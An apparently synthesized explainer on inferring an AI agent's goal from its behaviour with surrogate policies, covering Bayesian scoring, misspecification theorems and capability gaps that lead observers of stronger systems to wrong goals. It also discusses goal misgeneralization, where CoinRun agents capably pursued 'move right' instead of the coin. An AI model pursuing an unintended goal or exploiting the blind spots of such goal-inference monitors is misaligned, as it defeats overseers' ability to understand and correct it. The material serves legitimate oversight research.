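# Capability mismatch between surrogate policies and the AI agent whose goal is being inferred

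## How an agent's goal is inferred by comparing it with surrogate policies

A surrogate policy is a planner or trained program that pursues one known goal, and an observer uses it to predict what another agent would do if it had that goal. Observers use surrogates when they cannot determine an agent's goal directly. They list the goals the agent might have, build a surrogate for each, and check which surrogate's behaviour is most similar to the agent's. This comparison can mislead when the surrogate and the agent being tested, called the target agent, differ in capability, meaning how well each can achieve a goal it is pursuing. This difference is called the capability gap. A target agent that is more skilled than a surrogate, less skilled, or skilled at other things may behave differently from it even though both pursue the same goal.

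The methods come from goal recognition and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Goal recognition picks, from a list of candidate goals, the one that best explains an agent's observed actions. IRL, as defined in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), infers an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. IRL searches a much larger space, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) mentions the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which is compatible with anything an agent does. A short list of candidate goals removes much of this ambiguity, but the true goal may be missing from the list.

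How much an error in the inferred goal matters depends on why the goal is being inferred. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who uses IRL only to copy a skill can accept a reward function that does not match the demonstrator's intentions, as long as the copy works. The mismatch is a problem for someone who wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve.

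A Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability that each action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward. The reward is a number given at each step, and it encodes the goal because the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error, making actions that lead to reward more likely.

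### Scoring the candidate goals

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) uses a simple form of the procedure. Each candidate goal has a reward function that gives a reward of 100 when the agent reaches the goal and nothing otherwise. A standard learning algorithm uses this function to fill in a table with an estimate of the future reward for every action in every state. Making high-valued actions more probable turns the table into a policy, which is the surrogate for that goal. When observations of the target agent arrive, the program scores the observed actions against each surrogate, without further learning or planning, and selects the goal with the best score. One of the scores adds up the table's values along the observed path. Another finds when the target agent first took an action that the surrogate would hardly ever take.

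A planner can do the same job without training. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) computes two lowest-cost plans for each candidate goal, one that includes the observed actions and one that does not. The lower the first plan's cost is relative to the second's, the better the goal explains the actions.

Bayes' rule turns such scores into probabilities. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used it to model how people guess the goals of figures moving through a maze. With the probability of each step written out, it reads:

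P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)

Here π is the surrogate for that goal, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. P(goal) is the prior, the goal's probability before any observation. The prior can be equal for all goals or favour some of them. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a prior that favours goals the agent can reach with little effort. The left side is the posterior, the goal's probability after the observer accounts for the behaviour. The sign ∝ means that the observer computes the right side for every candidate goal and rescales the results to add up to one.

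In a simple example, an agent on a grid can step up, down, left or right. Goal A is four cells up and four to the left of the start, goal B is four cells up and four to the right, and each has a prior probability of 0.5. At every step, the surrogate policy for each goal takes each of the two moves that bring it nearer that goal with probability 0.45, and each of the other two with probability 0.05. The target agent moves up once and then left twice. The step up has probability 0.45 under both surrogates, so it leaves the odds even. Each step left has probability 0.45 under the surrogate for A and 0.05 under the surrogate for B, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine. After all three steps, the odds are 81 to 1 and the posterior probability of A is about 0.99.

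In most of this literature, a single number, β, controls how consistently a surrogate takes the action with the highest expected value. The surrogate almost always does so when β is high and acts nearly at random when β is low. Baker and colleagues note that a high β fits shortest paths very well but erratic ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none of them closely.

### Whose ability the probabilities describe

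In a modified version of the grid, a tunnel runs from a cell two up and three to the left of the start to a cell next to goal B, which shortens the trip to B from eight moves to six. The target agent has learned to use tunnels, but the surrogate for B has not. For an agent that can use the tunnel to reach B, the useful moves are up and left, each with probability 0.45, just as for an agent that pursues A. The correct posterior after three moves is therefore one half for each goal, but an observer who relies on the surrogate still arrives at odds of 81 to 1 for A.

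The multiplication in both cases is sound. What went wrong is an input. The rule calls for the probability of the actions given the goal and the target agent's ability, and a surrogate supplies their probability given the goal and the surrogate's own ability. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, express the point formally. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward, where "planner" covers all the skill, limits and biases that lead from wanting something to acting on it. The probability of a behaviour given a reward is then a sum over possible planners:

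P(behaviour | reward) = Σ P(behaviour | reward, planner) × P(planner)

The left side is undefined without some assumption about P(planner). An observer who relies on one surrogate per goal implicitly assigns probability one to the surrogate's way of planning. Skalse and Abate call the assumed link between reward and behaviour a behavioural model, and they call an error in it misspecification. They derive exact conditions under which misspecification corrupts the inferred reward.

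Goal recognition researchers have long built the assumption into their models. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, a paper about agents that only partly observe their surroundings, Ramírez and Geffner explicitly state that the agent and observer share the whole model of the task except for the agent's goal. In their example, an agent searches three drawers for item A, item B or both. Item A is in drawer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise in drawer 2, and the agent has a 0.2 chance of overlooking an item that is in front of it. After seeing the agent open drawer 1, then drawer 2, then drawer 1 again, the observer raises the probability that the agent wants only A from 0.4 to 0.53. Returning to drawer 1 makes sense for an agent that may have missed A the first time, but not for one that never overlooks an item. The observer can interpret the return only because the model includes the correct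 probability that the agent will overlook an item.

In their maze experiments, Baker and colleagues similarly told participants that the figures could pass through gaps in walls. Knowing this, participants rated a goal as less likely when a figure walked around a wall with a gap that offered a shortcut to that goal. If the figure had been too wide for the gap, its detour would have been no evidence against that goal.

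### Weaker, stronger and differently skilled surrogates

A surrogate weaker than the target agent misses efficient routes, as in the tunnel example, so the true goal loses probability each time the target agent takes one. Ramírez and Geffner's experiments show this effect with a real planner. One task was to infer which of 20 words an agent was spelling with lettered blocks, using observed actions from optimal plans. With a tenth of the actions visible, an optimal planner ranked the true word among the most likely in every problem, though on average six words tied for first. A greedy planner, which stopped at the first plan it found, never ranked the true word among the most likely. With all the actions visible, the greedy planner succeeded in 73% of the problems and the optimal planner in 100%. The difference was smaller in the other five domains, so a weak surrogate does not always make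 the inference much worse.

When the surrogate is stronger than the target agent, the agent's mistakes lower the probability assigned to its true goal. An earlier version of the same planning method accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observations. Ramírez and Geffner describe a walker on an 11 by 11 grid who takes a roundabout path to one of six possible destinations. No optimal plan for any destination matches the path, so the earlier method would have ruled out all six, including the one the walker reached. Their probabilistic version allows for the detours and identifies the right destination by the eleventh step. Lowering β also allows for mistakes, but it treats every mistake as random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that human errors are systematic, and that repeated errors of the same kind distort an inference that assumes noise.

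Two agents can also be equally good overall but have different skills. Suppose the surrogate can climb but not swim, and the target agent can swim but not climb. Both may reach the far side of a lake in the same time, but neither would predict the other's route. Adjusting β cannot fix this, because no value of β gives the surrogate the ability to swim. Even a difference in habit can matter. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who can reach the grocery by two equally fast routes and always takes the one through a park. If she sets off in the other direction, a recognizer that assumes only efficient walking still rates the grocery as likely as her workplace, while someone who knew her habit would consider the workplace more likely.

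### Why surrogates of powerful systems tend to be weaker

Building surrogates takes a lot of computation because the work must be repeated for every candidate goal. Elhadad and colleagues remark that training one policy per goal often takes millions of interactions with the environment. Planning can also be slow. The planner-based method used as a benchmark in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) needs an optimal partial plan for every goal at every time step, so it scales poorly with the number of goals and steps.

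If an observer has twenty candidate goals and one hundredth of the compute that the developer used to train the target agent, each surrogate can get one two-thousandth of the developer's compute. Giving every surrogate as much compute as the target agent would mean repeating the developer's training run twenty times. Some shortcuts may exist, such as starting all the surrogates from one shared model, but without them an observer of a frontier system should expect the surrogates to be less capable than the system.

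Amado and colleagues found that surrogates recognized goals accurately even when their training ended before they had learned to reach those goals well. They tested these "poor solvers" on 210 problems with four candidate goals each, drawn from block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi and grid navigation. A half-trained surrogate for such a puzzle can act inefficiently and still tend to favor actions that lead toward its goal. It is harder to say whether it would also do so when the target agent has options that the surrogate never discovered, and these puzzles offer few such options.

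### Capability failure and goal failure

When an agent does not achieve the goal its designers intended, it may be unable to, or it may be competently doing something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished these cases using the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then placed it at random. The trained agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

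An agent that dies or gets stuck on the way shows a capability failure. The agent that ran to the coin's usual place shows a goal failure, because it kept its skills after the coin was moved but used them to pursue the goal of moving right. Langosco and colleagues consider goal failures more dangerous because incompetence leads to accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

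The score alone does not show which kind of failure has occurred. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that picked up the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could come from a weak preference for coins, or equally from better survival, since an agent that avoids lava and monsters covers more ground and bumps into more coins. Langosco and colleagues got a clearer result with a test that required no additional skill. They made the end wall permeable to find out whether their agent's goal was to reach the wall or to move right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time. Stopping there would have been easy, so inability cannot explain why the agent kept going.

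Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal version of the distinction on a small grid, comparing how probable a path is for agents that each seek some square with how probable it is for arbitrary policies that seek nothing in particular. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeking agent. The path of a policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when its starting point changed, had a probability of 0.07. The calculation worked because the grid was small enough to cover every possible goal. For larger tasks, they suggest training a policy on each candidate reward and using its behaviour to supply the probabilities. This is the surrogate method, which they say is intractable in practice.

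A surrogate can also learn the wrong goal, as the coin agent did. An observer who wanted a surrogate for "collect the coin" might well have trained this same agent on the same levels and ended up with a surrogate for "move right". More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Until the observer has tested the surrogate with the coin in different places, a mismatch with the target agent could come from the surrogate's goal as well as its ability.

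Two questions therefore need evidence. Under what conditions does a target agent depart from what the surrogate for a goal would do only because the agent or the surrogate is incompetent? And under what conditions does a capable agent pursuing that goal behave like an agent with a different one?

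## When a wrong assumption about ability produces a wrong goal in theory

More observations do not necessarily correct for a wrong assumption about ability. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior concentrates as observations accumulate, and if the surrogates have the wrong abilities, it can concentrate on the wrong goal.

### Where the posterior settles

Suppose an observer is deciding between goals A and B and watches the target agent face the same choice many times. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication of the odds into a running sum, where π_A and π_B are the surrogates for the two goals:

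log odds of A over B = log prior odds + Σ log [π_A(aᵢ) / π_B(aᵢ)]

The prior enters once, while the sum gains a term with every observation. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches its expected value under the target agent's real behaviour, p. This expected value is a difference between two KL divergences:

average change per observation → D(p‖π_B) − D(p‖π_A), where D(p‖π) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / π(a)]

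The KL divergence D(p‖π) measures how badly π predicts actions drawn from p. It is zero when p and π are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the agent acts in many states, the observer averages the divergence over the states the agent visits.

With enough observations, the posterior therefore settles on the candidate goal whose surrogate has the smallest KL divergence from the target agent's behaviour. If a wrong goal's surrogate is closer to that behaviour than the true goal's surrogate, the posterior settles on the wrong goal, and a prior that favours the true goal only delays this. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) uses the same averaging step to analyse maximum likelihood, which selects the reward function that makes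 the observed actions most probable.

In the extreme case, the surrogate for the true goal never takes some action. If the target agent takes that action even once, the divergence is infinite and the observer permanently rules out the true goal. Giving every action a probability of at least 0.001 prevents this, but each time the agent takes the action, the odds still shift by a factor of 500 towards a rival goal whose surrogate takes it half the time. Such actions are common when the observer's model lacks some of the agent's options (see "Why a stronger agent may pursue the same goal in unpredicted ways").

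### A strong agent judged by weak surrogates

Two paths lead from a fork, and both reach places A and B. The left path is the shorter way to A, but it has a locked gate beyond the turn-off to B. The target agent wants to reach A and can pick the lock, so it goes left on 90% of its trips. The observer's surrogates are weaker. The surrogate for A can seldom open the gate and has learned to go left on only 20% of trips. The surrogate for B does not need to pass the gate and goes left on 60% of trips. The observer sees only which path the agent takes at the fork, and initially considers A and B equally likely goals.

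Each trip to the left multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.6/0.2, or three, and each trip to the right halves them. The average evidence for B is 0.9 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln 0.5, or 0.92 nats per trip. After five trips, the expected log odds are 4.6 nats, or odds of about 99 to 1 for the wrong goal. A is ahead after five trips only if the agent goes left at most once, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,200.

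With capable surrogates, the same behaviour supports the true goal. Suppose the surrogate for A goes left on 90% of trips, as the target agent does, and the surrogate for B goes left on 50%. Each trip then favours A by 0.37 nats on average. The expected log odds correspond to about 6 to 1 for A after five trips and reach 99 to 1 after 13. Weak surrogates therefore make the observer nearly certain of the wrong goal in fewer than half the trips that capable surrogates need to establish the right one.

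| Surrogate | Trips to the left | KL divergence from the target agent, in nats per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, goal A | 20% | 1.15 |
| Weak, goal B | 60% | 0.23 |
| Able, goal A | 90% | 0 |
| Able, goal B | 50% | 0.37 |
| Overconfident, goal A | 99.9% | 0.37 |

The surrogate for A does not have to match the target agent exactly. Against a rival that goes left on 60% of trips, it scores higher if it goes left on 61%. A surrogate for A can also be too good. The one in the last row of the table almost never goes right, so each of the target agent's occasional trips to the right counts against it heavily enough that the weak surrogate for B scores higher by 0.14 nats per trip. Weak surrogates also caused a reversal in the Treasure experiment, described under "Experiments that vary the gap in ability between surrogate and agent".

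### Relative and absolute fit

The posterior compares the candidates only with one another. In the example, the weak surrogate for B predicts the agent better than the weak surrogate for A, but it still misfits by 0.23 nats per trip. An observer can detect this misfit by checking whether the surrogate for B would plausibly behave as the agent does. If the agent goes left on 18 of 20 trips, the odds in favour of B are about 97 million to 1, yet the surrogate for B would go left 18 or more times in 20 trips only about 0.4% of the time. The observer should conclude that neither surrogate describes this agent.

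The observer can become confident in B before seeing clear evidence that the surrogates don't match the agent. If the agent goes left on its first five trips, the odds are already 243 to 1 for B. But the surrogate for B would go left five times in a row about 8% of the time, so few observers would suspect a mismatch.

In a complex task, an observer can't work out by simple counting how well a surrogate should fit, because some of an agent's behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who knows its goal and abilities. At the fork, the target agent's variability means that any predictor has a loss of at least 0.325 nats per trip, and the surrogate for B has a loss of 0.551. The difference of 0.23 nats is the misfit. An observer can estimate the minimum loss by training a predictor on the agent's past behaviour, without reference to any goal. Hong and colleagues did something similar with ten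 people who played Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a descending craft onto a landing pad. They trained a policy to imitate the players, then used it to measure how far a near-optimal pilot diverged from human play.

A poor absolute fit does not show whether the surrogates have the wrong abilities, the true goal is missing from the list, or both. A good fit also does not prove that a surrogate has the agent's goal. If the surrogate for B had a quirk that made it go left on 90% of trips, it would fit the agent perfectly and still represent the wrong goal.

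### Errors about ability that an inference can tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions are harmless. They imagine an observer who knows the agent's policy exactly and searches all possible reward functions for one that would produce this policy under an assumed behavioural model. An error in the model is harmless if the observer always ends up with a reward function equivalent to the true one. Under the looser of their two standards, reward functions are equivalent if they have the same best policies, and under the stricter one, if they rank all policies in the same order.

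How wrong an observer can be about an agent's ability and still infer the right goal depends heavily on the observer's model of the agent. If the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally, any error can produce a wrong goal. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with β times its expected value. This model yields a reward function with the right best policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often. It also ranks all policies correctly even if β is wrong, but not if anything else is. A third common model assumes that the agent balances reward against keeping its behaviour random, and it ranks all policies correctly only if the observer is wrong about nothing except the weight on randomness.

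These results show a difference between noise and lack of skill. An agent that makes random errors still takes the best action most often, and the observer does not need to know the error rate. Lack of skill can change which action is best, as it does for the weak surrogate for A at the fork, so inference that is robust to noise is not necessarily robust to lack of skill.

The tolerance for noise is also less useful to someone with a short list of surrogates. The overconfident surrogate for A ranks left highest, as the target agent does, but the comparison still selects B. Skalse and Abate's observer would keep searching until some reward function reproduced the 90% exactly. An observer with two fixed surrogates cannot continue the search, which is another reason to check absolute fit.

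#### Wrong transition probabilities and discount rates

Many differences in skill can be described as differences in transition probabilities, the chances that an action leads to each possible next state. Working on the gate usually opens it if the agent can pick locks, but leaves it shut otherwise. Short-sighted planning corresponds to a low discount factor, the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step the agent must wait for it.

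Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that none of the three standard models tolerates any error in either quantity. The proof covers nearly every plausible model, but it requires the inferred reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true reward. They presumed that slightly wrong values would produce a reward with similar best policies, but left the question open.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how wrong assumptions affect the inferred goal, using a measure of distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. They proved that with any error in the transition probabilities or the discount rate, however small, a distance below 0.5 can't be guaranteed. In the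 worst case, then, a tiny error about ability can leave the observer with a reward function unrelated to the true one.

One of their examples uses a grid whose edges wrap around. When a clumsy agent tries to move right, it goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. It slips in the same way in the other directions. A sure-footed agent always goes straight. Suppose that under one goal, any step to the right, straight or diagonal, earns 1 point, while under the other, a diagonal step to the right earns 2 points and a straight step to the right loses 1 point. Under both goals, steps to the left have the opposite scores. Trying to move right then earns the clumsy agent 1 point on average under either goal, so both goals produce the same behaviour. A sure-footed agent would go right under the first goal and left under the second.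 An observer who assumes that the clumsy agent is sure-footed will therefore conclude that it wants to go right, even if it has the second goal.

A wrong assumption about the discount rate can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a goal gives an extra 90 points for starting a detour and takes away 100 points one step later. An agent with a discount rate of 0.9 values the later loss at 90 points, so the change does not affect its choice. An agent with a discount rate of 0.8 values the loss at 80 points, so it gains 10 by taking the detour. With larger amounts, a smaller difference in discount rate has the same effect. If the goal gives 900 points now and takes away 1,000 later, an agent with a discount rate of 0.89 gains 10 points by taking the detour.

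Even when the assumed abilities are correct, a slight error in the observed policy can undo the guarantee, because an agent acts almost the same whether it slightly wants an outcome or slightly wants to avoid it. Skalse and Abate show that excluding very small rewards does not solve the problem, because a reward function can be large in parts that don't affect which policy is better and tiny in the part that does.

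Few observers would list goals this contrived as candidates, and the theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that one problematic pair of reward functions is enough to void a guarantee, even if the inference works for most others. Restricting the candidates can remove such pairs. For instance, if every candidate rewards only a single transition, a wrong discount rate does no harm because it does not affect which policies are best. A short list of natural goals is a similar restriction and should prevent many of these failures, but not all, since the fork example involved only two ordinary destinations.

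### When the error in the goal stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion by making stronger assumptions. They describe a reward function by its parameters, θ. They measure the error in the inferred goal as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the assumed model as its KL divergence from the agent's behaviour.

Their first theorem shows that, for any task with continuous actions and any finite set of observations, an agent can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model, in every state and for every reward function, and still lead an observer to infer parameters whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers earn the most reward if the parameter θ is near 0, and high numbers earn the most if θ is near 1. The agent's θ is near 0, but it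 greatly overrates a narrow range of numbers right next to 1. An observer who sees it pick 1 infers that θ is near 1. The range can be so narrow that the agent's policy hardly differs from the model.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the agent's error has to fall exactly on the actions the observer sees. The KL condition supports this view: if the surrogate for the true goal is very close to the agent's behaviour, then over many observations only an even closer surrogate can fit better. In the example, the agent would rarely pick a number from such a narrow range, and further picks would reveal the mistake.

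Their second theorem gives a condition under which the error stays bounded:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the agent and the assumed model

The condition is strong log-concavity. As θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, c, so it has a single peak. Roughly, once an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it must not become more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become more rewarding. The condition can fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine cells in which moving up is the best choice when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

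When the assumed model has the wrong transition probabilities or discount rate, the paper shows that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the size of that error. However, the constant of proportionality can be very large. For transition probabilities, it is twice the number of actions times the largest reward, divided by the square of one minus the discount rate. In the paper's grid tasks, with five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98, the constant is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities then guarantees only that the divergence is at most 750 nats, which is too loose a bound to be reassuring.

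Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. In the grid tasks, an agent chose between a risky route past lava to a distant goal and a smaller reward nearby, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated agents underestimated that risk, but the observer assumed they knew it. As the agents' error grew, the error in the inferred reward grew sublinearly with the KL divergence. The same happened in Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the position of the landing pad from partly trained pilots. Ten people also played the game, and they tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the assumed model from a near-optimal pilot to an imitation of these players, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

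These results are good evidence that moderate errors about ability need not be disastrous, but they do not cover a weak surrogate and a strong agent, because the unfinished and human pilots were less skilled than the model the observer assumed. The observer also had to infer only one number in each task, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. They also criticize using squared distance, since two reward functions can be far apart by that measure and still rank all policies in the same order.

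The two sets of theorems disagree mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the goal can be. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of parameters fits the agent's behaviour best. This excludes pairs like the two goals on the slippery grid, which produce identical behaviour in a clumsy agent. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, so their guarantees have to hold for every such pair.

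### Inferring goal and ability together

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who assumes nothing about an agent's ability cannot determine both its ability and its goal from behaviour alone. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy regardless of the reward.

The target agent at the fork, for instance, may want to reach A and know how to pick the lock. It may want to reach B and wrongly believe that the left path is shorter. Or it may want to avoid A but plan so badly that it reliably picks the worst action. This last account fits because reversing both the reward function and the planner always leaves the behaviour unchanged. Watching the agent in more environments does not rule out any of these accounts, since each can be extended to match whatever the agent does there.

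When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. By this measure, some of the simplest accounts are absurd. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the agent's policy. Another assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to anything else. The reversed account is hardly longer than the original, since it adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. Choosing the simplest account therefore cannot show whether the agent wants to reach A or avoid it.

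Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Their claim that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd accounts is a conjecture, based partly on how intricate human biases are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and do so more strongly for some goods than for others. A sensible account of an artificial agent might be much simpler, but the problem of the reversed account would remain.

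People nevertheless infer one another's preferences all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to err, and that people did not learn these from observation alone. They hope an algorithm given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

In the fork example, suppose the observer does not know how able the target agent is and gives equal probability to the weak and the able version of each surrogate. After the agent goes left on 18 of 20 trips, the able surrogate for A fits the behaviour far better than the other three, and the odds are about 87 to 1 in favour of A. With the weak surrogates alone, the same 20 trips gave odds of 97 million to 1 in favour of B. The observer only needed to include roughly the right level of ability among the possibilities.

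The improvement disappears if the observer also allows for an agent that wants B and goes left on 90% of trips by mistake. This agent behaves exactly like the able agent that wants A, so the odds return to about even and stay there however many trips the observer watches. The observer can rule out the mistaken agent only with information from outside these trips, such as a test of whether the agent knows which path is shorter.

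### Predicting a competent agent in a new environment

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal and has seen it act competently may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much uncertainty remains. They assume that the agent has a world model (a representation of what causes what) and chooses the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each of its actions in the environment where the observer watched it.

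The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels. The AI has learned exactly how patients respond to each treatment. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one of the levels. Two world models fit everything the observer has seen but make different predictions for these patients. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI that wants patients to recover could choose either treatment, depending on which model it has learned.

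Bellot and colleagues express the uncertainty as a range for the agent's preference gap, the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 in the agent's own estimation. The gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the whole range were above zero, the observer could rule out treatment 0. In the example, weaker assumptions about the agent's competence or its goal widen the range:

| What the observer assumes | Range of the preference gap |
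|---|---|
| The agent has the known goal and predicts the effects of treatment exactly | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The agent has the known goal, but its predicted probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| When a patient recovers, the agent's own goal counts this as a success at least 90% of the time | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The agent's own goal may be unrelated to recovery | −1 to 1 |

They also consider an agent that notices a difference between two actions only if it exceeds some threshold. The observer can rule out an action for this agent only by showing that another action is better by more than the threshold, so an agent with a higher threshold is harder to predict.

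These limits also apply to surrogates. Even if an observer trained a surrogate for the right goal until it performed exactly as well as the target agent in every familiar situation, the two could have learned different world models. If they then chose different treatments for patients on the second drug, the difference would not be evidence that they had different goals.

The ranges are conservative because they include every world model that fits the data, however implausible. Bellot and colleagues prove that the ranges narrow when the agent is grounded in several environments, since fewer world models fit all of them. If the agent knows that part of its environment has changed but the nature of the change is completely unspecified, the observer cannot rule out any action.

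## Why a stronger agent may pursue the same goal in unpredicted ways

A novice playing chess against a world champion cannot predict the champion's next move, but can confidently predict who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compares the former champion Garry Kasparov with an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky would guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he could find himself, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his prediction of the result.

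Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on a collaborative website about AI alignment, explains why a stronger agent's moves are hard to predict. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Kasparov, could play equally well by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers were weaker players, so they could not have predicted every move, but they knew it would try to win. An observer of such an agent becomes less sure of its actions and more sure of their outcome. The page calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

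A surrogate that chose the target agent's action in every situation would achieve the goal as well as the agent does. A surrogate that achieves less must therefore act differently in some situations, even if it has the right goal. This does not establish how often the two differ. The agent's whole advantage might come from one move in fifty, or the agent might act differently from the surrogate at every step.

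### Predicting outcomes instead of actions

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if they had started from another part of the city. To be confident, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets.

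This suggests that a capability gap should make a surrogate's predictions of outcomes less inaccurate than its predictions of actions. In the fork example from the previous section, the target agent wants to reach A and usually goes left through the gate, while the weak surrogate for A usually takes the longer path on the right. Suppose that every trip ends at A or B, and that the target agent reaches A on 98% of its trips, the surrogate for A on 95%, and the surrogate for B on 5%.

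| What the observer scores | Misfit of the surrogate for A, in nats per trip | Misfit of the surrogate for B, in nats per trip | Average evidence per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path taken at the fork | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.92 nats for B |
| Place reached | 0.01 | 2.84 | 2.83 nats for A |

Each arrival at A multiplies the odds for A by 19. Five arrivals give odds of about 2.5 million to 1 for the true goal, whereas five observations of the path gave expected odds of about 99 to 1 for the wrong goal.

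The data processing inequality supports inferring goals from outcomes instead of complete sequences of actions. Grouping many sequences into one outcome can never increase the KL divergence, so the surrogate for the true goal fits outcomes at least as well as it fits sequences. But grouping can also improve the fit of the other surrogates, so outcomes help only if different goals lead to different outcomes.

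In a long task, misleading evidence from actions can outweigh the evidence from the outcome. Suppose the agent makes ten decisions on the way to A, and each doubles the odds in favour of B because the surrogates lack the agent's skill. Together, the decisions favour B by 1,024 to 1. Arrival at A divides those odds by 19, so an observer who combines all the evidence still favours B by about 54 to 1, even though the agent has reached A. If the observer has reason to believe the surrogates are weak, it is better to score only the outcome.

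#### Where the prediction of the outcome comes from

The weak surrogate for A could predict the outcome on its own because it had another way to reach that outcome. A weak chess surrogate has no other way to beat a champion, so it loses if an observer runs it to the end of the game.

Arbital illustrates the problem with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's move. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is possible because the observer lacks the computing power to work out what these move-by-move probabilities imply for a whole game. The observer expects Deep Blue to win because of a separate assumption about its competence, and an observer who uses weak surrogates has to add this assumption too.

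A move that surprises the observer is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the move probably has a merit that the observer missed. Material published by the Future of Life Institute applies this to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Human professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes, when they should have concluded that its moves were better than they had thought, or that the moves they preferred were worse.

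Surrogate scoring does not make this allowance. However, an observer who attributed every surprise to skill could explain away any behaviour. The chess examples avoid this problem because everyone knows the players want to win. *Vingean agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an observer, Bob, who knows that Alice wants cheese and that she knows everything he does and possibly more. When Alice turns left, Bob concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. If he did not know what Alice wanted, he could not tell whether she had found a better route to the cheese or was looking for something else.

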